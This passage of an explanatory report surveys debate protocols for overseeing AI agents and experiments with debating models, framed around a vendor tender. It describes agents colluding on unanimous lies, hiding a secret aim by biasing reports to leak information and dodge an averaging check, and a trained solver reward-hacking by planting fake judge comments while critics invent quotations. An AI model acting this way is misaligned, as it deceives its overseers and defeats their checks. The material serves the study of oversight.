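A random ranking does this more systematically. Before the economists choose their cases, the politician publishes a random ranking of every set of four cases that either economist might submit. The economist who submits the higher-ranked set wins, so each submits the highest-ranked set available to her. Someone with 32 cases can form 35,960 different sets of four, and someone with eight can form only 70. The wrong economist therefore wins with probability

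$$\frac{70}{35{,}960+70}\approx0.2\%.$$

If each cited only one case, the figure would be 8 in 40, or 20%. The politician has to publish the ranking in advance. If he drew it after receiving the submissions, each economist would have only one set in the draw and the wrong one would win half the time. The full ranking would be too long to print, but he could publish a random key and rank each set by a hash computed with that key.

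He can do even better if each economist knows which cases the other has. He "highlights" each possible set of cases they could submit at random, with a probability of about 0.45%. A highlighted set beats one that is not highlighted, and he flips a coin in advance to decide the winner between each pair of highlighted sets. On average, the stronger side has about 162 highlighted sets and the weaker side has 0.3, so the stronger side can almost always find a set that beats everything its opponent could submit. Heckett and Conitzer calculate that the right economist wins at least 99.99% of the time.

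More generally, let $r$ be the number of submissions available to the side that should win, divided by the number available to the other side. If neither side knows what the other has, the random ranking has an error of $1/(1+r)$. Heckett and Conitzer construct contests in which every rule has an error of at least $1/(2r)$, so no rule can do much better in general. If the two sides know each other's options, the smallest possible error falls faster than $1/r^k$ for any power $k$.

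More evidence can hurt the side that should win. In one example, modelled on rock-paper-scissors, each side has one piece of evidence and can work out from it which piece the other has. A suitable rule then always picks the right side. If that side instead has all three pieces, it can no longer tell what its opponent has, and every rule picks the wrong side at least a sixth of the time.

Finding an error-free rule can also be hard. Heckett and Conitzer prove that deciding whether one exists is NP-complete, so no known algorithm can do it efficiently in every case, although a computer can quickly calculate the error of any proposed rule from a complete description of the contest. That description can itself be enormous. If the politician recognises 200 historical periods that the economists might cite, the table of possible submissions has about 65 million rows and as many columns. The random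 methods avoid this search, and their small errors may be acceptable.

In the tender, these rules would reward the vendor with more successes, even if its failure rate were higher. C has 170 successful migrations from 2025. If A began 50 migrations and reversed one, it has 49 successes. If the organisation asked each vendor for four successes, C would win the random ranking more than 99% of the time. The organisation should use such a contest only for questions where the side with more cases should win.

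## Debate protocols and what they guarantee

In Heckett and Conitzer's contests, each side submits its evidence once. If the agents can also reply to each other, the judge can leave most of the checking to them. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed this in *AI safety via debate* (2018) as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Two agents each answer a question, possibly with the same answer. They then take turns making short statements, and a judge picks the winner. The game is zero-sum, so each agent gains by exposing the other's mistakes. The proposal rests on the hypothesis that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

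Suppose the organisation will pay whatever the migration turns out to cost, so a vendor can win with a low estimate and exceed it later. B's true cost is €70,000, but its agent submits an eight-line estimate of €58,000. The agent entered €3,000 for a software licence that costs €15,000. A's agent has the same documents and challenges the total.

| Round | B's agent states | A's agent disputes |
|---|---|---|
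| 1 | Lines 1–4 cost €30,000 and lines 5–8 cost €28,000 | Lines 5–8 |
| 2 | Lines 5–6 cost €11,000 and lines 7–8 cost €17,000 | Lines 5–6 |
| 3 | Line 5 costs €8,000 and line 6 costs €3,000 | Line 6 |

The judge checks that each pair of figures adds up to the disputed amount, then looks up the licence in the supplier's price list and declares A the winner. B's agent could not have won by choosing other subtotals, because two correct subtotals cannot add up to a false total. If the estimate had been right, B's agent could have given correct subtotals throughout, and A would have lost whichever line it chose. An estimate with a million lines would take 20 rounds and still end with one look-up.

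Irving and colleagues also asked how hard a question such a debate could settle if the judge can do only fairly quick calculations. With one agent, this judge can check a proposed solution, such as a completed sudoku. With two agents and enough rounds, it can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, even if the calculation would take astronomically long. One example is whether the first player can force a win in a game of Go with a limited number of turns. Nobody can inspect every possible game, but two perfect players need to play only one, and the judge only has to count the score. In symbols, the first agent wins on question $q$ if

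$$\exists x_0\,\forall x_1\,\exists x_2\cdots\; H(q,x_0,x_1,x_2,\dots)=1 .$$

This means that the first debater has an opening statement $x_0$ such that, for every reply $x_1$, it has a further statement $x_2$, and so on, until the judge $H$ accepts. Irving and colleagues present the result only as an analogy, and it assumes perfect play by agents with unlimited computing power. Later protocols are designed to avoid that assumption.

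### Cross-examination

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) describes a debate in which two agents are given a question, instructions for answering it and a source of human judgement that both can consult or predict. The first agent carries out the instructions and writes down every step. The second names one step that it considers wrong. The judge reads only that step and whatever it relies on, and the first agent wins if the step is correct. An honest agent always wins, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power, and needs to do little more work than carrying out the instructions once.

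This is a simple use of cross-examination, which lets the judge read selected parts of the debate and the participants question separate copies of an agent. The copies cannot communicate, so a lying agent risks contradicting itself. To question a separate copy of a language model, it is enough to ask the question again without the earlier debate in the model's input.

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) shows that the judge can settle a debate over a calculation of $s$ elementary steps by reading only $\log_2 s+3$ bits. For about a million steps, that is 23 bits. Twenty identify the disputed step, and the other three are its result and its two inputs. If the answer depends on all $n$ bits of the input, the judge must read at least $\log_2 n$ bits in any debate.

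Some steps are matters of opinion, such as whether a study has a serious flaw. In the 2023 protocol, the first agent predicts what share of people would say yes. If the opponent objects, the organisers ask human raters, and the first agent wins if its prediction was close enough. The protocol accepts true claims at least 60% of the time and false ones at most 40%, and repeating it widens the gap. The number of ratings doesn't depend on the length of the argument, but it does depend on $K$, which measures how far small errors in individual judgements can shift the final answer. Even with $K=1$, the published formula gives about 20 million ratings of the disputed step, so the result is a proof of principle, not a usable procedure.

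The other limitation is that the first agent has to write out the whole argument in a form that people could check. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that this written argument can be far too long to produce even when the agent's own calculation is short.

### Obfuscated arguments

The agents can avoid writing everything out if they expand only the disputed part, as in the debate about B's estimate. But a dishonest agent can then split an easy question into parts that nobody can check. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with an example from the researcher Beth Barnes. The question is whether a number is prime, when it is in fact the product of two very large primes. A quick test shows that it is not prime but doesn't reveal its factors. The dishonest agent claims that it is prime, divides the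 range of possible factors into intervals and claims that none of them contains a factor. The honest agent knows that at least one of these claims is false, but neither agent knows which. To find out, they would have to factor the number, and much of modern encryption relies on this being infeasible.

In the tender, A's agent might be sure that nobody could do the job for €58,000 but not know which of a thousand lines is too low. If it guessed among ten parts at each of three levels, it would reach the false line once in a thousand debates. The judge can't accept "there is a mistake somewhere", because a dishonest challenger could say that about any long argument. Barnes described the problem in 2020, after it came up in experiments.

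### Prover-estimator debate

The 2025 protocol no longer requires the challenger to find the error. One agent, the prover, answers the question and splits its argument into subclaims, using an agreed rule for how they support the conclusion. The other agent, the estimator, estimates the probability that each subclaim is true. The prover picks one subclaim and says whether its estimate is too high or too low. They repeat the process on that subclaim and continue until a human judges the last one.

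The payoffs replace a simple verdict. In each round the estimator pays the prover a multiple of

$$s\,(z-p),$$

where $p$ is the estimate and $s$ is $+1$ if the prover called it too low, $-1$ if too high and 0 if it did not object. In the last round, $z$ is the human verdict, 1 for true and 0 for false. In earlier rounds, $z$ follows from the estimator's own probabilities for the next set of subclaims, so the estimator loses money by contradicting itself. The stakes rise towards the last round. The prover also receives a small initial payment that depends on how well its answer agrees with the estimator's first estimate.

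Suppose one of ten subclaims is false and neither agent knows which. The estimator gives each a 90% chance of being true. If the prover picks one and calls the estimate too low, it gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 once, so its expected gain from obfuscation in this round is zero.

An honest prover can secure a positive average payoff against any estimator if it knows the answers to all its subclaims and its argument is stable. An argument is stable if, when each subclaim's answer has a probability of at most $\varepsilon$ of being wrong, the conclusion changes with a probability of at most $\rho\varepsilon$, where $\rho$ is a fixed and preferably small number. The estimator can keep a dishonest prover's average payoff low even if the argument is unstable. However, a correct but unstable argument, such as a long proof in which every step must hold, can lose. The first version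 of the paper defined stability incorrectly, which made its main theorem wrong. The July 2026 correction defines stability using the error probability of each subclaim separately.

Two weaknesses remain. The bound on the estimator's computation contains the factor $2^{3q}$, where $q$ is the number of subclaims at each level. This factor is about a billion for ten subclaims. The guarantee against dishonest provers also holds only on average over many questions, and the estimator's winning strategy may depend on the prover's strategy.

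### The block-sensitivity protocol

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) replaced the estimates with a random draw. Suppose C's agent claims that C reversed at most 20 of the 200 migrations it began in 2025, and supports this with a list of 198 successes and two reversals. In fact, C reversed 30. If the claim is false, at least 19 of the 198 listed successes must be false. So if A's agent picks a listed success at random and the judge asks that customer, a false claim has at least a 19 in 198 chance of being caught, or about one in ten. Here 28 entries are false, so each draw has a 14% chance of finding one, and 20 draws have about a 95% chance of finding at least one.

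For other kinds of argument, the challenger gives each subclaim $i$ a weight $t_i\ge 0$ and draws one subclaim with probability proportional to its weight. It chooses the weights to have the smallest possible sum, provided that any set of answers whose reversal would overturn the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. This sum is the argument's fractional block sensitivity. In the example, each listed success has a weight of $1/19$, so the sum is $198/19\approx10.4$. If the conclusion is false, the false answers together weigh at least 1, so the challenger draws one of them with a probability of at least 1 divided by the sum.

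The full protocol starts with a question, an agreed rule for combining answers and a limit $\rho$ on the sensitivity. The defender states its answer and splits it into subclaims, each with its own answer. It loses at once if these answers do not imply its claim or if the sensitivity exceeds $\rho$. Otherwise the challenger draws a subclaim and the defender splits that one in turn. After $d$ levels the judge checks the last subclaim, and the defender wins if the judge agrees with its answer. A false claim fails in each run with a probability of at least $\rho^{-d}$. With $\rho=4$ and three levels this is 1 in 64, so 300 runs expose a false claim more than 99% of the time. If each claim splits into 99 subclaims, checking every subclaim at the third level would take 970,299 checks.

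Because of the limit on sensitivity, the organisation can ask for an exact figure, but the claim it puts up for debate should have some margin, such as "at most 20 reversals". If C's agent had to defend "exactly two reversals", a single false entry would overturn the claim, and the sensitivity would be 200.

Honesty is a dominant strategy for both agents on every question. A defender with a true claim and an argument within the limit wins every run by answering correctly, whatever the challenger does. If the claim is false, a challenger that follows the drawing rule has at least the stated chance of exposing it in each run, whatever the defender does. Neither agent has to predict the other's behaviour, whereas the estimator in the 2025 protocol may have to.

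Li and colleagues also prove that no other rules could do much better. Suppose the challenger and the judge work together, see the whole structure of the argument and put $m$ questions to human judgement. If every step has a sensitivity of at least $\rho$ and the final subclaims are all different, they can be right with probability $1-\varepsilon$ only if

$$m\ge(1-2\varepsilon)\,\rho^d .$$

For $\rho=4$, three levels and 99% reliability, the two need at least 63 questions, because the errors could always lie where they are least likely to look. The bound treats human judgement as a black box, so a faster protocol would have to use some knowledge of how people reach their verdicts.

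### When only one side has the records

These guarantees mostly assume that both agents can find out the same things. Irving and colleagues compare debate without this equal access to debating whether a coin landed heads when nobody ever reveals the coin. In the tender, each vendor's agent can read only its own vendor's records, which weakens some protocols more than others.

| Protocol | What the challenger must be able to do | If it cannot read the vendor's records |
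|---|---|---|
| Repeated halving (2018) | Say which half is false | It has to guess, and finds one false line among eight once in eight debates |
| Cross-examination (2023) | Check every written step | It can find faulty reasoning but not false entries |
| Prover-estimator (2025) | Give estimates that the prover cannot improve on | It can lose to a prover with inside knowledge |
| Block sensitivity (2026) | Understand how the parts support the conclusion | It can still draw an entry at random |

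The prover-estimator protocol protects the estimator only when both agents have the same information. In the example with ten subclaims, a prover that knows which one is false can pick a true one, call its 90% estimate too low and gain 0.1 every time. The proof constructs the estimator's strategy from the prover's abilities, so it does not cover a prover that has information the estimator lacks.

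The block-sensitivity protocol suits the tender best. Li and colleagues note that the challenger doesn't need to know whether the defender's answers are right, so A's agent can challenge C's list without having seen C's logs. The protocol amounts here to a spot check with calculated odds, in which C has to open only the entries drawn.

A spot check works only if C doesn't control the evidence for each entry, so the judge should ask the customer or read a log that an outside service signed.

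C could also leave failures off the list. If it omitted 28, it would list 172 migrations, with 170 successes and two reversals. Every entry would be true, so no number of draws from the list would expose the omissions. The organisation therefore needs an independent count of the migrations C began, perhaps from invoices. A's agent can also help, because A later took over several of C's customers. Naming one customer who is missing from the list would show that the list is incomplete, even if the agent doesn't know C's true failure rate.

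The organisation could also give both sides the same records by letting A's agent read C's logs on a sealed computer that releases only the number of the entry it disputes. Cross-examination would then work as intended, and A's staff would see none of C's business data. But neither this nor a random draw helps with facts that no record contains, such as whether C's lead engineer intends to leave.

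### Unequal ability, unreliable judges and collusion

If one agent is much more capable than the other, it may tell lies that the other cannot refute. Irving and colleagues propose using the same model on both sides, which is easy in a laboratory. But vendors would choose their own agents, and the richest might buy the best one. The organisation could instead supply one model for both sides and let each vendor provide only the documents. It could also hold each debate twice with the speaking order reversed, since speaking first or second may be an advantage.

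The judge has to be reliable on the last small question, because the outcome of the whole debate depends on that answer. Irving and colleagues worry that people accept arguments whose conclusions they already believe, and suggest a majority vote among several judges. A vote reduces random errors but not a bias that all the judges share. The 2023 protocol allows for disagreement among raters, but Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open what happens if human judgement is wrong on some questions.

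Small error rates matter more when a protocol needs many runs. If the judge wrongly rejects 1% of true subclaims, an honest defender would have a 95% chance of losing at least once over 300 runs of the block-sensitivity protocol. The organisation would have to compare the share of lost runs with the share expected from the judge's errors alone, which would be difficult if a false claim fails only about one run in 64.

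Agents that collude have no reason to object to each other's false claims. Irving and colleagues considered but rejected rewarding both agents for honesty, because the game would no longer be zero-sum and the agents could agree on consistent lies. In a zero-sum game, the agents can't both gain from colluding, but their vendors can still profit from a deal outside it. If A's agent let an inflated bid from B pass, B could charge the organisation €20,000 more and pay A half of that as a subcontractor. A challenger from outside the industry would have less to gain from such a deal, though it would probably know less about migrations.

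### Number of agents and speaking order

Agents can also settle on the same lie without arranging it beforehand. *Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates* (Sornwanee, 2026) models $n$ agents that all know which of two answers is true. They answer in turn, and each hears the earlier answers. If their answers differ, they present evidence and the user chooses an answer. If they all give the same answer, there is no debate and the user has to accept it. The agents that gave the chosen answer share a prize equally. In the main case, the truth is slightly easier to argue for, and the agents slightly prefer the user to be wrong.

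In equilibrium, all the agents tell the truth if their number is even, and all of them lie if it is odd. With two agents, for example, if they disagree, the one telling the truth wins the tie because the truth is easier to argue for. The second agent therefore always tells the truth, so the first would lose by lying.

With three agents, the majority wins. If the first two disagree, the third shares the prize with one other agent whichever side it takes, so it lies because it slightly prefers to mislead the user. The second agent foresees this and lies if the first did. The first also foresees this and lies because an honest answer would lose. All three agents therefore give the user the same false answer, and no debate takes place.

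If falsehoods are slightly easier to argue for and the agents slightly prefer the user to be right, the results reverse, and an odd number of agents produces the truth. The organisation is unlikely to know which case it faces, so it can't choose a safe number in advance. Sornwanee's results also require exactly two possible answers and very small biases.

Collecting the answers simultaneously would only partly help. With three agents, it would make unanimous honesty an equilibrium, but unanimous lying would remain one, because an agent that told the truth alone would be outvoted. The organisation should therefore not treat agreement among the three vendors' agents as proof that their answer is true, and could require a challenge even when they agree.

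### Accurate claims that serve another aim

A debate can reach the right verdict while an agent uses it for something else. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, give the example of an agent that argues, correctly, that a bridge is unsafe. It selects evidence that also suggests neglected maintenance as the cause, which nobody asked it to assess. Their framework, strategic interactive oversight, describes the agent's overall payoff as

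$$U=\Phi+\lambda\Psi ,$$

where $\Phi$ measures success at the official task, $\Psi$ measures success at the hidden aim, and $\lambda$ is how much the agent cares about the hidden aim. The danger lies in the set of strategies that do well enough on $\Phi$. If many arguments would win the debate, the agent can choose the one that best serves $\Psi$.

Holland and colleagues calculated how much hidden information an agent can leak through the 2023 protocol for matters of opinion. In their model, the agent wants to reveal a hidden yes-or-no fact to whoever reads the debate. It raises every probability it reports by a small amount $\Delta$ if the fact is true and lowers it by $\Delta$ if not. As long as $\Delta$ is less than $1/(16d)$, where $d$ is about $150K$, its chance of winning stays within about 1.3 percentage points of the honest result. The information it reveals over $T$ steps grows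 at least in proportion to $\Delta^2T$, until the reader is almost certain whether the fact is true. Larger biases reveal more per step, but the opponent is more likely to notice them.

The leak may be slow. With $K=1$, a bias is harmless up to about 0.04 percentage points, and at that level $\Delta^2T$ reaches 1 only after nearly six million steps. The theorem leaves out a constant factor, so this figure indicates only the order of magnitude, but it suggests that short debates leak little through this channel.

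To detect such a bias, Holland and colleagues let the opponent challenge the average of the last $W$ reports as well as any single one. Random errors tend to cancel out in an average, but a constant bias doesn't, so the check can detect biases of $1/(d\sqrt W)$ or more. An agent with a bias that large wins at most one debate in 150, while an honest agent with a true claim still wins at least 60% of the time. The window has to be longer than 256 steps for the check to detect any of the biases that the first calculation found harmless to winning, and the judge has to assess every step in it. An agent could probably evade the check by switching the direction of its bias in a pattern known to the intended reader, because the deviations would then average out.

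The check cannot detect when an agent chooses true facts selectively. Suppose A's agent could refute C's list by naming any one of five missing customers, and it picks the one whose story also embarrasses B. The claim is accurate and C deserves to lose the point, but the organisation now thinks less of B without having asked about B. The organisation can limit this by having software make the random draws, so the challenger can't choose the entry. When only the challenger knows which customers are missing, the organisation could ask it for all their names and have a neutral tester report only how many were real.

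## What experiments with debating models show

The guarantees above hold when the debaters play well and the judge answers the last small question correctly. Both conditions may fail in the tender, where vendors' agents would argue before a busy employee or another language model. Researchers have measured how often real judges reach the right answer after hearing models argue.

Many papers use "debate" for a different setup, in which several models answer the same question, read one another's answers, revise their own and then vote. The models share a goal, and no outsider decides. *Stance Entropy and Judge Evaluation in Multi-Agent Debates* (2026) replaced the vote with a decision by a strong model. This helped small models most on multiple-choice questions, and helped less with stronger models or on legal and multi-step questions. The organisation, by contrast, knows less than the agents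 it hears. In most of the experiments below, a weaker or less informed judge hears models argue for an answer and then decides.

### What researchers compare

To find out whether an opponent helps, researchers compare debate with simpler arrangements.

| Arrangement | Who argues | Who chooses the side |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | Nobody | Not applicable |
| Consultancy | One adviser | The experimenter, who assigns the wrong answer half the time |
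| Open consultancy | One adviser | The adviser |
| Debate with assigned sides | Two opposed advisers | The experimenter |
| Proposer–critic debate | One model answers and another assesses the answer | The proposer; the critic may be free to agree or may have to object |

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that anyone deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in the position of a consultancy judge. But consultancy experiments assign the model a wrong answer to defend half the time, which nobody does in everyday use. That assignment makes consultancy look worse, and debate look better by comparison. It is fairly realistic for a vendor's agent, though, because C's agent will argue for C whatever C's logs contain.

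### Evidence the judge has not seen

The early experiments gave debaters a story that the judge could not read. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) reports that the first attempts, with one or two turns of argument between people, did not significantly improve judges' accuracy. In 2023 Julian Michael and others succeeded with skilled human debaters but not with GPT-4. *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk on this research, describes stories of 5,000 to 8,000 words that the debaters could take certified quotations from.

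Khan, Hughes and colleagues then got good results from AI debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). Two copies of GPT-4-Turbo read a science-fiction story and argued for different answers to a question about it. The judge had to pick one of the two answers, so guessing would be right half the time.

| | Human judges | AI judges |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 60% | 48% |
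| Consultancy | 78% | 54% |
| Debate | 88% | 76% |

An AI judge that could read the story was right 92.5% of the time.

Claims were checkable largely because debaters could quote the story. Software searched the text for each quotation and marked it as verified only if it found the same words. The judge had instructions to trust only verified quotations. A debater could still interpret a real line unfairly, but an invented line would not be marked as verified. In the tender, an entry from a log signed by an outside service would serve the same purpose.

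A genuine quotation can still mislead by what it leaves out. In the 2023 experiments, many of the judges' mistakes in consultancy happened because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence. In a debate, an opponent who has read the same story can quote what was left out.

This may also explain why Khan and colleagues found that more persuasive debaters made the judge more accurate, while more persuasive consultants made it less accurate. To make the models more persuasive, they generated up to 16 drafts of each argument and kept the one that another model predicted the judge would prefer. This selection helped the debater with the correct answer more than its opponent, but when a consultant argued unopposed, it helped more if the consultant had the wrong answer.

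Debate helps less when the judge can read everything. In 2024 Kenton and others extended the comparison to mathematics, programming, logic and images, where debate had a smaller advantage over consultancy and did not consistently beat a judge who answered alone. Part of debate's success with hidden stories therefore came from giving the judge evidence the judge could not otherwise see.

### Errors the judge can check

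A judge may see the whole problem and still miss a mistake in the solution. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested whether a critic helps such a judge, using 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles. A proposer wrote a solution and argued for it. In the debate version, a critic also said whether it agreed and why. A weaker model then judged the solution right or wrong.

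Plain accuracy would flatter a judge that accepts everything. Suppose 74% of solutions are right, so that such a judge has an accuracy of 74% although it never catches an error. Elasky and colleagues instead used macro-F1. For one kind of verdict, such as "wrong", let $P$ be the share of those verdicts that are justified and $R$ the share of wrong solutions that receive one. The score for that kind of verdict is

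$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R},$$

and macro-F1 is the average of the scores for "right" and "wrong". The judge that accepts everything gets only about 0.42.

The table shows how many points (hundredths of the score) the judge gained when debate replaced consultancy. The last column shows how often the judge did its own checking, according to a review of transcripts in which it reached the right verdict.

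| Task | Debater | Judge | Gain | Judge checked (consultancy → debate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 14.0 | 99% → 98% |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 14.0 | 88% → 91% |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.7 | 100% → 100% |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 1.4 | 82% → 31% |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 | 67% → 53% |

The last two changes are not statistically significant, and a simpler prompt for the judge cut the first gain to 7.3 points. In the three successful pairings, the share of wrong solutions that the judge accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, and the judge rejected about as many correct solutions as before. The critic gave the judge something specific to check, such as an input that made the program fail.

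Elasky and colleagues conclude that the critic must be better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and that the judge must treat the critic's words as a claim to verify. In the two failed pairings, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the argument instead of checking it. Because both conditions failed together and there were only five pairings, the experiment cannot show how much each condition matters.

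One independent critique provided nearly all the benefit, and further argument added almost nothing. In 94 to 99% of cases, judges who saw only the opening statements reached the same verdict as judges who also saw the rebuttals. On the programming problems, a second adviser defending the proposer's answer did not help either.

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) has the models work together, instead of competing, to reduce their disagreement to simpler points that the judge can verify. This raised judges' accuracy by 12.9% on average. Rival vendors have less reason to cooperate, but the organisation could require both agents to name the smallest fact they disagree on before either argues about it.

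### Judges with beliefs of their own

Judges often have an opinion before the debate starts. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, with 507 people and several AI judges. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, on ten technologies such as supersonic aircraft. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended an assigned statement for three turns of up to 100 words. The judges chose a statement before and after the debate.

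| Judge | Right before | Right after | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% | Yes |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% | Yes |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | No |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | Yes |

In a separate group that heard a single consultant, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, so one-sided advice did not help them. The gain from debate is encouraging, but the debate group began below the 50% expected from guessing. Some of its improvement may therefore be a return towards chance, and its final 57.6% is not far above chance.

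Most of the AI judges already knew the facts, so the debate mainly added a well-argued falsehood. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks, and less when it has to change the judge's mind. When they instructed Claude Sonnet 4 to hold a false belief about the technology, its accuracy fell from 13.1% before the debate to 8.1% after it. With the same instruction, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 3.5% to 20.2%. The models were also told to change their view if the debate gave them strong reasons, so some of these results may reflect how each model handled conflicting instructions.

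People were right more often when they said they were confident. In the pooled data, 61.3% of all answers after the debate were right, compared with 74% of those given with a confidence of at least 75 out of 100. The organisation could therefore send the cases where its judge is unsure to an auditor.

### Style and speaking order

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested whether a debater can win votes by changing how it argues. Two models argued over who was guilty in a detective story. Both had the same facts and could not invent new ones. Liu and colleagues then rewrote one side's arguments by making them longer, adding jargon, inserting logical fallacies or repeating an early framing to anchor the reader. The side they rewrote sometimes accused the real culprit and sometimes an innocent suspect.

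Each of 369 participants read one of 68 debates and named the culprit. The rewriting moved votes towards the manipulated side by 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). This figure measures the shift from a neutral position, so a side was about 17 points more likely to win when it used the tricks than when its opponent did. The estimated effects of the four techniques ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant on its own.

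Liu and colleagues first showed each rewritten debate to six AI judges and kept it only if at least one judge moved towards the manipulated side and none moved away. The result therefore shows that manipulations selected this way affect people, and ordinary jargon or padding may have less effect. But a vendor could select in the same way by testing drafts on AI judges before submitting one.

Participants were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Speaking first may have helped, but differences between the stories could explain some of the gap, because there were only four stories and each kept the same speaking order throughout.

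Two findings suggest how to protect a judge from being misled. The 88 participants who correctly identified the manipulated side voted for it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the others. Participants whose written explanations focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those whose explanations did not. Neither comparison proves that a warning or a checklist would help, because more careful readers may have been better at spotting manipulation, focusing on evidence and judging correctly.

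### Debaters that learn to exploit the judge

In all these experiments, the debaters had not been trained on the judge's verdicts. A vendor whose agent takes part in hundreds of tenders could train it on the results. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reported the first training of this kind that made judges more accurate. Its debaters argued assigned sides about stories the judge could not read.

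Kenton and colleagues studied a longer training run. Their model, similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash, solved mathematics problems and received a reward whenever the judge, a weaker model called Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, accepted the solution. In the debate version, the same model also played a critic who argued that the solution was wrong. The solver's reward was the fraction $r$ of the judge's eight votes that it won, and the critic's reward was $1-r$. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to measure the results.

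| Source of the reward | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge who also hears a critic | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

The critic closed 45% of the gap between the judge and an answer key. More importantly, the solver trained without a critic later learned to fool the judge, a failure known as reward hacking, so its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. By the time training was 30% complete, about 90% of its solutions contained comments that appeared to come from the judge or a critic. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500. With a critic, accuracy stayed near its peak and the judge's verdicts remained about as reliable as before.

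The critic can fool the judge too. In early trials without a word limit, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won on almost every problem, whether or not the solution was right. Limits of 50 to 150 words corrected this imbalance but left less room to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think that debaters will learn to exploit the judge unless the rules restrain them.

A weaker judge made this worse. When the researchers switched off the judge's reasoning and limited it to fewer than 50 words, the critic routinely invented quotations and falsely claimed that the solver had misread the question. Letting the solver reply restored accuracy almost to the level of the standard judge with a single critique. Rebuttals therefore seem to matter more when the critic has learned to bluff than in Elasky and colleagues' debates, which used untrained debaters.

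A similar experiment by Wells and others was less successful because, although their solver became more accurate, their critic learned to win with baseless objections. Kenton and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the task. Wells and others used a model that could already solve most of the problems, so they had to cut its reasoning short, whereas Kenton and colleagues' model still had a lot to learn about both solving and criticising.

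The researchers disagree about whether the critic needs training at all. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, looked for a cheaper test in *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* (2026). It generated 50 solutions to each problem and 50 critiques of each solution, then simulated a model that submits the best of $n$ attempts. If the judge ranks $N$ solutions from 1 (worst) to $N$ (best), the solution with rank $k$ is submitted with probability

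$$\left(\frac{k}{N}\right)^n-\left(\frac{k-1}{N}\right)^n .$$

If a model has 50 equally likely solutions and submits whichever of ten attempts the judge likes most, the judge's favourite of the 50 has an 18% chance of being submitted, compared with 2% if the model submits its first attempt. On programming problems, selecting solutions this way led the judge to accept more of them, but fewer were correct. Adding a critic removed this effect. Selecting the most damaging critiques too made almost no further difference.

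Kenton and colleagues, in contrast, found in preliminary trials that a fixed critic worked no better than no critic. Arcadia Alignment's main tests covered only 28 problems, and selecting among existing answers cannot produce the tricks that a model learns gradually across thousands of problems. A fixed critic may therefore be enough against an agent that tries ten drafts but fail against one that has trained against the judge for months.

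### Panels of judges

Several judges should make fewer mistakes than one if their mistakes are independent. AI judges tend to make the same ones. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.94 to 0.97 between the errors of judges based on Qwen3 models. Accuracy was 46.3% with one such judge, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. A standard formula shows why. If $n$ votes have a pairwise correlation of $\rho$, they carry as much information as

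$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent votes. Five votes with a correlation of 0.95 are worth 1.04.

Using different models helps only partly. The same study found that mixing model families did not make the judges' errors independent when they all received the same prompt. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that the best single judge beat the panel, because majority voting diluted its verdict with weaker judges' votes, which largely repeated one another. Earlier work found that panels of small, diverse models could beat one large judge, so a panel may still be worthwhile when nobody knows which judge is best.

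The choice of judges on a panel can also favour one side. In *Who Judges Matters* (2026), judges from all four model families tested favoured answers from their own family. Vendors who knew which models were on the panel could use the same models to write their submissions.

Judges can be less accurate when they discuss their answers than when they vote silently. Carro and colleagues set up panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, some with a true belief about the topic and some with a false one. When the panel had to agree, judges in the minority changed their answers 53.8% of the time, compared with 5.1% for judges in the majority, and the panel's accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. When agreement was optional, outnumbered judges gave in more often when they were right than when they were wrong. In panels of seven judges drawn at random from five different models, discussion raised accuracy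 from 58.3% to 64.3%. Those judges also had different personas, so the mix of models may not be the only reason for the improvement.

Human panels did somewhat better. After the debate, majority votes were right 62.5% of the time, and votes weighted by confidence 65.3%. Individuals in the pooled data were right 61.3% of the time, so voting added only a few points. Discussion among the judges did not improve accuracy.

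### What carries over to vendors' agents

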